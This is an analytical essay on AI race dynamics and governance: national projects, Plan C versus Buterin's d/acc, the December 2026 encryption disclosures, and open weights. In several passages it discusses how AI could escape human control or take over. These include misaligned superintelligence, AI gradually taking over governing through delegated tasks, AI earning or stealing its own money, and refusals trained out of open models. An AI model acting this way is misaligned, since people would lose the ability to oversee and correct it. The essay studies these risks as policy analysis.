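Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this. China might not realize what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. America might keep its progress secret, but a project that large would show up in power consumption, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but that project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Finally, China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety work.

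MAGIC doesn't entirely avoid this. As proposed, it would start with national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries that oversee most advanced AI development. If China weren't among them, it would see a group of its rivals restricting its chips while planning the only legal superintelligence. Taiwan also matters because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

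Even a cautious government may race to build superintelligence if it fears that a rival will build it first. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. If inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the same leaders would hold back.

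Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented scores:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so on these numbers even a very suspicious government should hold back.

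However, the result depends heavily on the score of 2 for winning alone. If that score were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident in China's restraint for its own restraint to be the better choice. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who want a national project would give winning a high score because they expect a victorious democracy to use its power well.

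Katzke and Futerman think winning the AI race may not be worth much. The winner might lose control of an AI built in a hurry. Even if it didn't, the few people in charge of the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over its enemies. These are also d/acc's two reasons for making an exception of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium.

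The weak point of a treaty is verification. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and so easy to inspect. By the end of 2026 that looks doubtful, because companies sell their most capable models to ordinary customers, and the skills that make a model good at repairing software also make it good at breaking into it. Inspectors would probably have to limit all large training runs, including commercial ones, which would make a treaty much harder to agree on.

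### Should the West merge its projects?

A more modest proposal would combine only the Western developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It concludes that nobody should be confident either way, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

They agree that merging would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps by less than people expect. Governments can regulate competing companies, and competitors do some useful things, such as looking for faults in one another's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead and have time to pause before superintelligence. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan. It would also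 be politically awkward for a project founded to beat China to pause when a pause mattered most.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have more money for protecting its weights and fewer systems to protect, but it would be the most valuable target in the world.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. With no other Western project, few outsiders would have both the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty in its AI and a motive to expose it. The public would probably get worse AI, since a monopolist doesn't need to sell its best model to keep up with competitors. Forethought also points out that there is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will be tied to the White House.

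Designers could give a merged project market mechanisms and legal limits, such as a ban on lobbying or buying media companies. The researchers doubt that these measures would last. Competing companies have to sell their AI to survive, but a monopoly would sell its AI only because of a policy, which it could change once it had enough power.

They also list ways they could be wrong. Governments might be unable to secure several projects at once or regulate them well. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field would. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept all their reasoning and still want the merger. A government monopoly might also be slow, which that person would see as an advantage.

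The analysis may be most useful for its alternatives to choosing between one project and many. A central body could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Or companies could stay separate but need the central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Regulators could also require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best, to keep its lead from growing too large. Each arrangement separates powers that MAGIC would combine, and some are probably compatible with d/acc. Buterin also doubts that a balance among many independent AIs would last without deliberate effort, so he has reason to want some common rules.

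### The encryption findings of December 2026

A real case of a few companies holding dangerous knowledge became public in December 2026. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that "post-quantum" encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, does not share the weaknesses.

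Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how a model had helped the company's researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. The company seems to have kept secret only the findings that could do damage.

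The government had known since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The article's summary compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". interstice (2026), who posted the text on LessWrong, was most struck by the report that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

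People who favour concentration can count this as a success, because the companies with the strongest models found the problem first, and on 2 December the agency publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody planned for, and that some of the consequences would be more frightening if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

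The week was not managed calmly, though. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), apparently mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. People outside the small circle couldn't check what its members told them.

The secrecy had made it hard to tell careful disclosure from slowing the research, and Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports only the first. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes coordination between the companies and the security agencies, and wants people to disclose dangerous findings carefully. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories.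 She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject. The two AI companies cited her argument in their own defence.

The companies' own experience supports her on this point. Two teams separately found weaknesses at about the same time, so a third could too. If open-weight models trail in mathematics by the same four to seven months as in hacking, the secret may be safe for less than a year. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, after expecting it to take several years. Organizations with smaller budgets will probably need longer.

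She may be too quick to dismiss the value of slowing down. If foreign laboratories are six months behind, a pause could leave a weakness undiscovered for six months longer. Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the American work, which would speed up the people the research was meant to guard against. But a pause would also have given defenders no reason to hurry.

From d/acc's point of view, the secrecy was useful because it gave people time to install a defence. Once a bank has installed the new encryption, its customers no longer depend on the discretion of OpenAI, Anthropic or the NSA. Nobody has a comparable defence against superintelligence that people could install by the middle of next year, and until somebody does, supporters of a single project can fairly ask what d/acc would do with the time instead.

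## Should safety-minded companies race ahead in order to pause later?

Companies could also buy time for safety work without an official monopoly by following the fallback that Scott Alexander calls Plan C. He defended it on 31 October 2026 in *Against SURA*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Over the next five weeks Buterin wrote a rebuttal, Alexander replied, and several others joined in. Most of them would like the whole world to slow down, but they disagree about what a company or its employees should do if the world doesn't.

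### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander took his labels from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and merged its longer list of plans into two. In Alexander's Plan A, governments agree on a worldwide pause that he hopes would last decades. Researchers would use the time to solve alignment or find ways to raise human intelligence, or governments would strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. Plan A would require public alarm, politicians who understand the subject, and technology for checking that nobody cheats.

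Plan C is for a world where no such agreement arrives in time. Companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the others. As their models approach superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead over the best of the other companies lasts, and use the time for alignment research. Then they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a less careful company catches up. Alexander wants them to pause as late as possible so that researchers can work with AI that is almost superintelligent. He calls the plan dangerous but supports it because he can't easily think of a better one for that world.

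By his account, most people in AI safety expected something like Plan C until about 2023. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT got the public's attention, but that they have now gone too far. He says newcomers have never heard of Plan C or think it is a plot to speed up AI, and some people would ruin its chances for a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A, or for none.

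Each step of Plan C depends on something that nobody has yet shown to be true:

| Step | What has to be true | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies widen their lead | Their progress doesn't speed up everyone else | Rivals copy ideas, hire staff and may steal weights |
| They stop together near superintelligence | They can tell when they are near it, and trust each other to stop | Whoever stops a month late gains a month |
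| They spend the lead on alignment | A few weeks or months of work will be enough | The AI that helps with the work may itself be misaligned |
| They release an aligned superintelligence just in time | They know how close their rivals are | A rival can hide its progress |

Even if all four steps succeeded, the careless company could still release a misaligned AI a month later. The aligned AI would have to protect everyone from it or stop the company from releasing it, and stopping the company would be the kind of "pivotal act" that Buterin objects to. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to work on alignment, and then gamble on a pivotal act. EconoTimes reports that Buterin describes Plan C as including a worldwide halt. Alexander's definition has no such step,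 so this is partly Buterin's reading. But without a halt, Plan C needs a defence strong enough to make one unnecessary, and Alexander's steps don't provide that defence.

### How long would the lead be?

Alexander gives examples of leads of two and six months, while CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month. The length of the lead depends on which companies count as careless. Chinese open-weight developers are some months behind. OpenAI is much closer to Anthropic, and CA23 considers its models obviously worse behaved than Anthropic's. The careful companies may have a lead of months if OpenAI is one of them, but Anthropic may have weeks if it isn't.

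Suppose, for illustration, that aligning a superintelligence would take ten years at today's pace of research. AI would have to make the research 20 times faster to finish within a six-month lead, and 120 times faster to finish within a one-month lead. Alexander reasonably expects some speed-up, since the researchers would have extraordinarily capable assistants. But experiments take time, and people would need to check the work of assistants that had not yet been shown to be trustworthy. The careless companies would have AI assistants too, so a lead that looks like six months today could shrink to three by the time anyone tried to use it.

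The best argument for an international slowdown that lasts years is that it would let researchers make mistakes and repeat experiments without relying on an enormous speed-up at the last minute. Plan C might be enough if alignment needs only a few months, but nobody knows how long it needs. Mowshowitz thinks alignment under Plan C could be either almost hopeless or difficult but quite doable, and that superintelligence might end badly even if somebody solved alignment.

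Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives another reason to want a lead. Companies can lower the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training and by delaying when something looks wrong. Both cost money, so he thinks only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he expects that the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (Mechanize, which wants to automate work with AI, sponsored the post, though Decker says this has no influence on his views.)

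Decker is probably right that careful work costs money. But his argument supports using up the lead a little at a time, whenever a model looks dangerous, while Plan C saves it for one long pause near the end. Frequent short delays would give companies some practice at stopping and let outsiders see whether they actually stop.

### Would the plan work as well for the wrong people?

Buterin's main objection would apply even if the lead were long enough. *Contra Scott on SURA* holds that Plan C is what Alexander's own older essays call a symmetric weapon, like violence. The argument "We are the good guys, so we must get there first" is just as useful to a group that is wrong about being good.

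Buterin explains his worry about sincere people by quoting a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's "block size war", a dispute in the 2010s over how much data each batch of transactions should hold. Both camps had ideals and made real sacrifices for them, but only one could win. Buterin asks what would follow if most human conflicts were like this and few were battles between right and wrong. People who crushed their opponents because they felt sure of their cause would then do much the same damage as selfish people.

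His remedy is to apply an old moral test and act in a way that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test. According to EconoTimes, he argues that if several laboratories adopted it, each would see a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, and all would race while claiming to protect the public.

The industry's history supports Buterin's objection. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would dominate AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative. Each new company was meant to be more careful than its rivals, and each added a competitor to the race. The objection applies even if the founders were all sincere, as they may have been.

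He goes too far, though, when he writes that Plan C and open national dominance amount to "basically the exact same thing". He compares Alexander's post to a message by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, that he finds domineering and jingoistic. Alexander and Suhail would want much the same behaviour from American companies today, and a foreign government couldn't tell their plans apart. But Alexander's plan includes a pause, and he would give up the race for a treaty.

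The main practical difference between the plans is therefore a promise about what companies will do in the future. Companies would have to keep that promise when the pressure to break it was greatest, with investors waiting and a rival close behind. A company could make the promise more believable by saying publicly which abilities would trigger a stop and letting outsiders check. Without such measures, Buterin's comparison is unfair to Alexander's intentions but fairly accurate about how rivals will react.

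### Alexander's reply

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander says he favours bargains in which everyone gains. His first choice is still a pause by every government, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to stop. He objects only to pressing the better side to surrender when bargaining fails.

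He offers four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil in American politics and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out partway through a race. He hates war but wouldn't urge Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like every country to disarm but doesn't think any should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. And he thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because he thinks bad people would otherwise dominate it.

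Pace thinks the AI race differs from these comparisons because the better side's plan is also deadly. In one of his alternatives, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a hundred nuclear explosions would cause human extinction, and a country stockpiles weapons to threaten the world before a worse country can. In a third, a social network is lethally addictive, and a competitor plans to be just as addictive until it has everyone's attention. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the worse group should reward the other one or punish it too.

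Pace is right about the main difference. Neither a Democratic victory nor staying on Twitter risks killing everyone. Nuclear weapons are the closest of Alexander's comparisons, but a country can keep them in silos for decades without using them. A company that follows Plan C intends to release its superintelligence, so the plan is dangerous whether or not it succeeds.

But Pace's examples include a government that can stop both groups, which is Plan A. If Mexico had no government and the cartels were certain to attack, a decent person might well join the militia. Alexander asks what to do in that situation, and most of Pace's analogies don't address this. In one that comes closer, an employee's safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than the competition. Pace asks whether the employee should stay. The answer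 depends on how much the slight advantage in safety matters and on whether leaving would make anyone stop.

### Who should stop, and when?

Buterin's essay uses the name SURA only for advice to employees, but the definition that Mowshowitz quotes from Alexander also covers companies and countries. Under that definition, a careful company would have to stop even if its rivals continued, and a careful country would have to restrict AI even if China didn't. Alexander adds that SURA has no plan for what happens then. A country that stopped alone would give up most of the lead on which Plan C depends, while an employee who quits takes away only one person's work. Much of Alexander's argument against SURA for companies and countries doesn't apply to Buterin's advice to employees.

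Mowshowitz objects to the act of building something that might kill everyone. He says he isn't a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but this seems to him wrong in that way. Buterin objects to a small group building superintelligence on everybody's behalf, whereas Mowshowitz's objection would hold even if the group were large and its leaders saintly. The moral rule can't settle the question by itself for someone who believes that another company will build the same AI more carelessly next month, but it does put the burden of proof on the builder, who needs more than a hope that the company is somewhat better than its rivals.

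Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which people survive involve some version of Plan C. He calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks that most actions that support one plan also help the other, and that a moderate form of SURA would probably help even Plan C.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance without one. The overall chance of survival is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Now suppose a campaign urging staff to quit raises the chance of a pause to 25% but weakens the careful companies, so that the chance of survival without a pause falls from 50% to 45%. The overall chance becomes 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 45%, or about 56%, slightly lower than without the campaign.

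If the chance of surviving without a pause was only 20%, the same campaign cuts it to 18% but raises the total chance of survival from 34% to 36%. The campaign helps whenever the chance of surviving without a pause starts below 36%. If, as Mowshowitz suspects, the campaign does no harm to Plan C, it helps at any starting chance up to 90%. So people who expect a race to end in disaster have good reason to urge others to quit, and people who give it a 50% chance of ending well have good reason to hesitate. Alexander believes the campaign adds little or nothing to the chance of a pause, which would leave only the harm.

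Geoffrey Irving, a longtime AI safety researcher, thinks companies have options besides stopping alone and racing to the brink. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped research on making its AI more capable and invite the others to follow. If they didn't, it would resume that research. In the meantime, it would move its staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing them. It could also define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every company at once.

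Irving says his version escapes Alexander's conclusions, and that seems correct. A pause of several weeks would use up a small part of the lead and would test whether competitors are willing to stop. Plan C relies on that willingness without testing it. The pause would also answer part of Buterin's complaint, because other people could see the company keep its word. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing too, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. A rival could claim to have stopped but continue in secret, or slow down just enough to keep the leader waiting.

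### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The companies had already publicly signalled support for a joint slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to the AI industry newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, had opposed the idea two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took it up. The companies wanted the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone.

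*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence against some commentators' claim that such appeals are a trick to raise share prices or to persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. But this doesn't answer Buterin, who can accept that Amodei is sincere and still not want him to hold a decisive lead.

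According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since published a second part, which sets out five things that AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. At about the same time, Anthropic delayed the release of its next model. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company's shares rose on the news, even as it faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as allies.

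The rise in the share price is mildly encouraging because it suggests that investors don't always punish caution. But they may also have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful. A company can also delay a release without pausing development, by holding a model back from customers while its researchers use it to build the next one. This would make the public safer for a while, but it would widen the company's lead and keep its best AI in a few hands. Judging whether Anthropic is pacing itself therefore requires looking at what it trains and uses internally.

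Amodei's proposal would move the world towards Plan A if governments passed binding limits and other countries accepted them. Until then, Anthropic can call for a slowdown and also stay in front, as Plan C recommends. This is not hypocritical in principle, since Alexander openly recommends preparing for both. But Buterin's worry about how rivals will react applies here too. A Chinese company that hears a leading American company ask everybody to slow down while it stays ahead has an obvious reason to suspect a trick.

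### Who would rule afterwards?

If Plan C worked, one or a few companies would own the most powerful technology in history, and the alignment problem would be solved, at least well enough. But an AI that obeyed the company or the government would bring back the danger of centralized human control, and if it followed its own values, even good ones, humans would have handed over control.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Alexander helped write, describes one such outcome. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the leading company slows down in time to make its AI safer, and a committee of executives and government officials ends up controlling the AI. Humanity survives, but its future depends on what a few unelected people decide.

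In November 2026 the companies argued in public about how much control humans should hand to AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood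 by its report.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for the AI of 2026, but it may not hold for superintelligence. A government could ask an AI to draft a budget, then to choose between two budgets, and later to run the treasury because it makes fewer mistakes than the minister. Each of these is a task, so a machine could come to govern people without their ever voting for it. The same competitive pressure made Buterin doubt whether the crew of *Star Trek* would keep command of their ship.

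Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far the plans of Anthropic and the other companies amount to letting their own AIs take over the world for the right reasons. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want this, but have no better plan and talk vaguely about doing something democratic. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is better than one is not to build superintelligent AI.

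Plan C makes this problem worse because the companies would use their whole lead on alignment and release the AI at the last moment, leaving no time for legislatures, courts or other countries to settle who controls it. If a month is too short to align a superintelligence, it is certainly too short to write a constitution for one. A company that wanted to follow Plan C without becoming a government would have to decide beforehand who controls the AI, and make that decision in a form its own executives couldn't change.

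The risk of tyranny also changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without a pause, but that in 30% of the cases where it survives, the winner becomes a permanent tyrant, which some people would consider as bad as extinction. The chance of a good outcome is then 35%, just low enough that the campaign to quit would help. This doesn't settle the matter, because a global pause could also produce a tyrant if one body had to enforce it. But someone could share Alexander's estimate of the extinction risk and still reject his conclusion.

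### What would Buterin do instead?

Buterin blames the problem on a change of attitude in AI circles around San Francisco. He thinks they have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook, aimed at finding rules that most of humanity could accept, to a "small-coalition" one, focused on which trusted group should win. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him arguing that pressure to keep a lead rewards secrecy and makes the trusted group narrower. According to the same article, the big AI companies' plans for sharing their wealth also favor citizens of their own countries, who might get a payment, while most people elsewhere would have no legal claim to anything.

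His sympathy for open-weight developers in China follows from this. American companies accuse some of them of "distillation attacks", which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Buterin can't take the accusation seriously, and he doesn't think people should judge all these developers as one group. Open weights conflict with Plan C, whatever their general merits, because every strong model that anyone can download shortens the lead that the careful companies hope to use later. Buterin would correctly see this as a limit on those companies' power, and Alexander would also be right to see it as a loss of time they need.

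Buterin also considers what he would do if he feared superintelligence more and trusted open weights less. EconoTimes reports that he would split a model and keep its parts in different countries, in what he calls a "transparent sandbox". He suggests several options for people at frontier companies who think the work is too dangerous, including quitting in public, moving to work that is entirely for the benefit of society, and leaving the field quietly and with dignity.

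The sandbox would avoid Plan C's problem of having to trust the winner. But several governments would have to agree on a design, store the pieces and forbid anyone from building a complete model elsewhere. Governments capable of that could probably agree on a pause too. So the sandbox is a way to carry out an agreement, and it doesn't help a careful company decide what to do next year if there is none.

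Buterin's criticism therefore leaves Alexander's question unanswered. Buterin has good reasons to distrust any company that plans to win first and share later, and the companies have so far done little to address those reasons. If diplomacy fails, he would have to rely on defences that are already widely available when the first superintelligence arrives, whoever builds it. People support Plan C largely because they don't expect such defences to be ready.

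## Why does d/acc not simply want many competing AIs?

Buterin trusts nobody to win the AI race, but he doubts that a balance among many competing AIs would last, and he thinks humans could lose out even if it did. Many opponents of a single AI project want such a balance. In his 2023 essay, Buterin calls their idea "polytheistic AI" and finds it interesting. Lots of people and companies would deliberately develop lots of AIs, so that none became far more powerful than the others. If an AI tried to seize power, or a person tried to seize power with one, its rivals would resist.

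### What it took to balance Ethereum

Buterin's doubts come partly from trying to keep Ethereum balanced in this way. Ethereum has no central computer. Thousands of operators check each new entry in its record of payments, using any of several programs, called clients, that separate teams write. A bug in a client that few operators use does little damage. But the network treats an entry as final once operators holding two thirds of the money at stake agree on it, so if operators with more than that share use the same client, a bug in it could make a false entry final.

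One client, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network. By November 2023 its share was below 45%, because people in the Ethereum community had decided that no client should run more than half of the network and had pressed operators to switch. They have also tried to limit the dominance of large staking pools, which combine many people's deposits, and to spread operators over more countries. Buterin compares this to the old libertarian dream of a market in which social pressure replaces antitrust regulators. He says it has succeeded to some extent, but only through deliberate effort.

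AI would be much harder to balance in the same way. Ethereum's clients all do the same job, so an operator loses little by switching to a less popular one, and everyone who owns the currency suffers if the network fails. A law firm that switched to a weaker AI for the sake of balance would lose clients to firms that didn't. Buterin adds that many markets outside Ethereum have turned out to be natural monopolies, where one large supplier has lower costs than several small ones. AI may be another, since training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

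### How a small lead could become permanent

Monopolies in other industries have often ended when a court broke them up or a new technology made them irrelevant. Buterin fears that an AI monopoly would be permanent. Through recursive self-improvement, the strongest AI could pull ahead very quickly, and he sees no force that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than humans.

How likely this is depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Suppose that an AI's ability, x, grows at the rate

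dx/dt = k × xᵃ

where k is a constant and a measures how strongly ability speeds up further progress. Suppose also that a follower starts with 90% of the leader's ability and improves by the same rule. The table gives the follower's position when the leader has become 100 times as able as it was at the start.

| Value of a | Percentage growth rate as AI improves | Follower's ability compared with the leader's |
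|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 99% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 90% |
| 2 | Rises | 8% |

When a is 2, a small head start becomes a twelvefold advantage. Yet in all three cases the follower stays equally far behind in time, because it later reaches every level the leader reached. People usually measure the gap between AI developers in months, so a gap that has held steady for years is weak evidence that the balance is safe.

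Nobody knows the real value of a. Experiments take time and chips, which lowers it. Followers can also copy the leader, which the formula doesn't account for. But a leader with a twelvefold advantage could use that advantage to sabotage the followers or buy them.

### Many rivals, same humans

Even a lasting balance of power among AIs might do little to protect people. The European powers of the nineteenth century mostly kept one another in check, but they still divided up most of Africa. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin recalls how people outside Europe learned in that century what it meant to face industrialized opponents without industry of their own. He expects that humans would still end up as pets in a stable world of many independent superintelligences, the same fate that made him dislike the Culture novels.

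Rivalry also makes people careless about safety. In 网易's *对话Vitalik* (2026), a Chinese-language interview from 6 November, Buterin puts the chance that AI or some other danger wipes out humanity at about 0.1. He says he can't be more precise, partly because of politics. Countries and companies all want safety, but they also want to win. If AI became very dangerous during a third world war, he thinks the greatest danger might be that people would think only about winning, rather than anything technical. Polytheistic AI would put more developers under this pressure.

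### Decentralization without defence

In a 2025 text that the website ChainCatcher republished in translation as *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin writes that many enthusiasts for decentralized AI pay too little attention to defence. If attacking stays easy, people may end up under a protector who never steps down, even if there are many AIs.

Email has gone through a mild version of this, as Buterin described in 2023. Nobody owns email and anyone may run a server, but the need to filter out spam has made it very hard to run a small server or start a new service. Most people now rely on a few large companies, which didn't have to seize control because users went to whoever could protect them.

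Groups without a leader also find it hard to agree on whom to act against. Buterin learned this from Gitcoin Grants, which divides money among projects largely according to how many people donate to each. Donors could signal that a project was good for everyone but not that one was harmful, so he proposed letting them pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups' difficulty in dealing with harm is why even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board.

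In a world of many AIs, someone would still have to decide whether an AI that looked dangerous really was. Its owners would deny the danger, and its rivals would have a reason to exaggerate it. Good defences reduce the number of such decisions. For example, a bank with secure software can keep hackers out without everyone first agreeing on who they are.

### The accelerationist reply

Accelerationists answer that putting someone in charge of AI's direction would be worse than any of this. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, co-wrote the 2022 notes on e/acc as "Beff Jezos." In April 2026 he debated Buterin on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source and decentralization affect who benefits.

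The 2022 notes leave it to capitalism to steer AI. Anyone else who steered it would have to know in advance which directions are dangerous, and would need power over everyone who preferred another direction. Andreessen's manifesto adds that markets prevent monopolies, since sellers who stop pleasing customers lose them. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wanted big companies, start-ups and open-source developers to compete freely, with no government protection for the big companies. He also wanted governments to use AI to strengthen society's defences against people who misuse it, which is close to d/acc.

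So far, events have supported this argument more than Buterin's fear of a runaway leader. Three years after his essay, no company has taken a lasting lead, and several are within months of the front. But customers can discipline a company only while it needs them, and an AI that could earn or steal its own money would not need customers. The argument also leaves out bystanders who never bought any AI, such as a patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers. Buterin accepts the warning about whoever does the steering, but in 2023 he was willing to tolerate some government intervention, if cultural pressure failed, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

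### Weights that anyone can download

Open weights are the hardest case for d/acc because they spread both power and danger. Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that only an open-weight model can really belong to its user, since a company that sells access can change the rules. If AI becomes the basis of the economy, he thinks, this could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

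Cheaper hardware makes this kind of ownership more practical. Stanford FSI's *China's AI Heist* describes capable open models moving from data centres to laptops and phones, where they can write code or answer questions without sending anything to a remote server. The US government could cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them, but it could not have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded. Outsiders can also examine an open model and adapt it to search their own software for bugs.

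The developer of a closed model can respond to a mistake by shutting down an abuser's account or withdrawing the model, but nobody can recall an open model or restore the refusals that somebody has trained out of it.

An open model doesn't let its user compete with the big companies, though. Alexander objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because in 2016 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a copy could have become a frontier developer. Better models turned out to need enormous computing power, and someone who downloads the weights today can use the model but can't build next year's model from it. Open weights are less dangerous than he once feared, but a weaker check on monopoly than their supporters would like. If companies stopped publishing weights, everyone else would keep the models they had while the closed companies built better ones.

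### What a six-month gap is worth

Alexander estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, and says the gap has been about that size for several years. This fits the British estimate of four to seven months for hacking. He argues that the gap limits the danger of an open model taking over, because if the closed models were aligned, they would have six months to warn people and prepare before an open model reached their current strength, and they would still be ahead when it did.

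However, Alexander also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the closed models may be no more reliable than the open ones. How much the gap between them matters also depends on the value of a. If progress speeds itself up, a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. The closed models could then easily defeat a rogue open model, but nobody could stop the companies that own them.

Alexander worries more about criminals, but he declines to campaign against open weights. He expects hackers to do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments will panic and ban open weights anyway. He takes comfort from the incompetence of most bioterrorists. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first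 and serve as a warning. He admits that there might be no small attack before a large one, because such attacks are very rare and AI is improving quickly.

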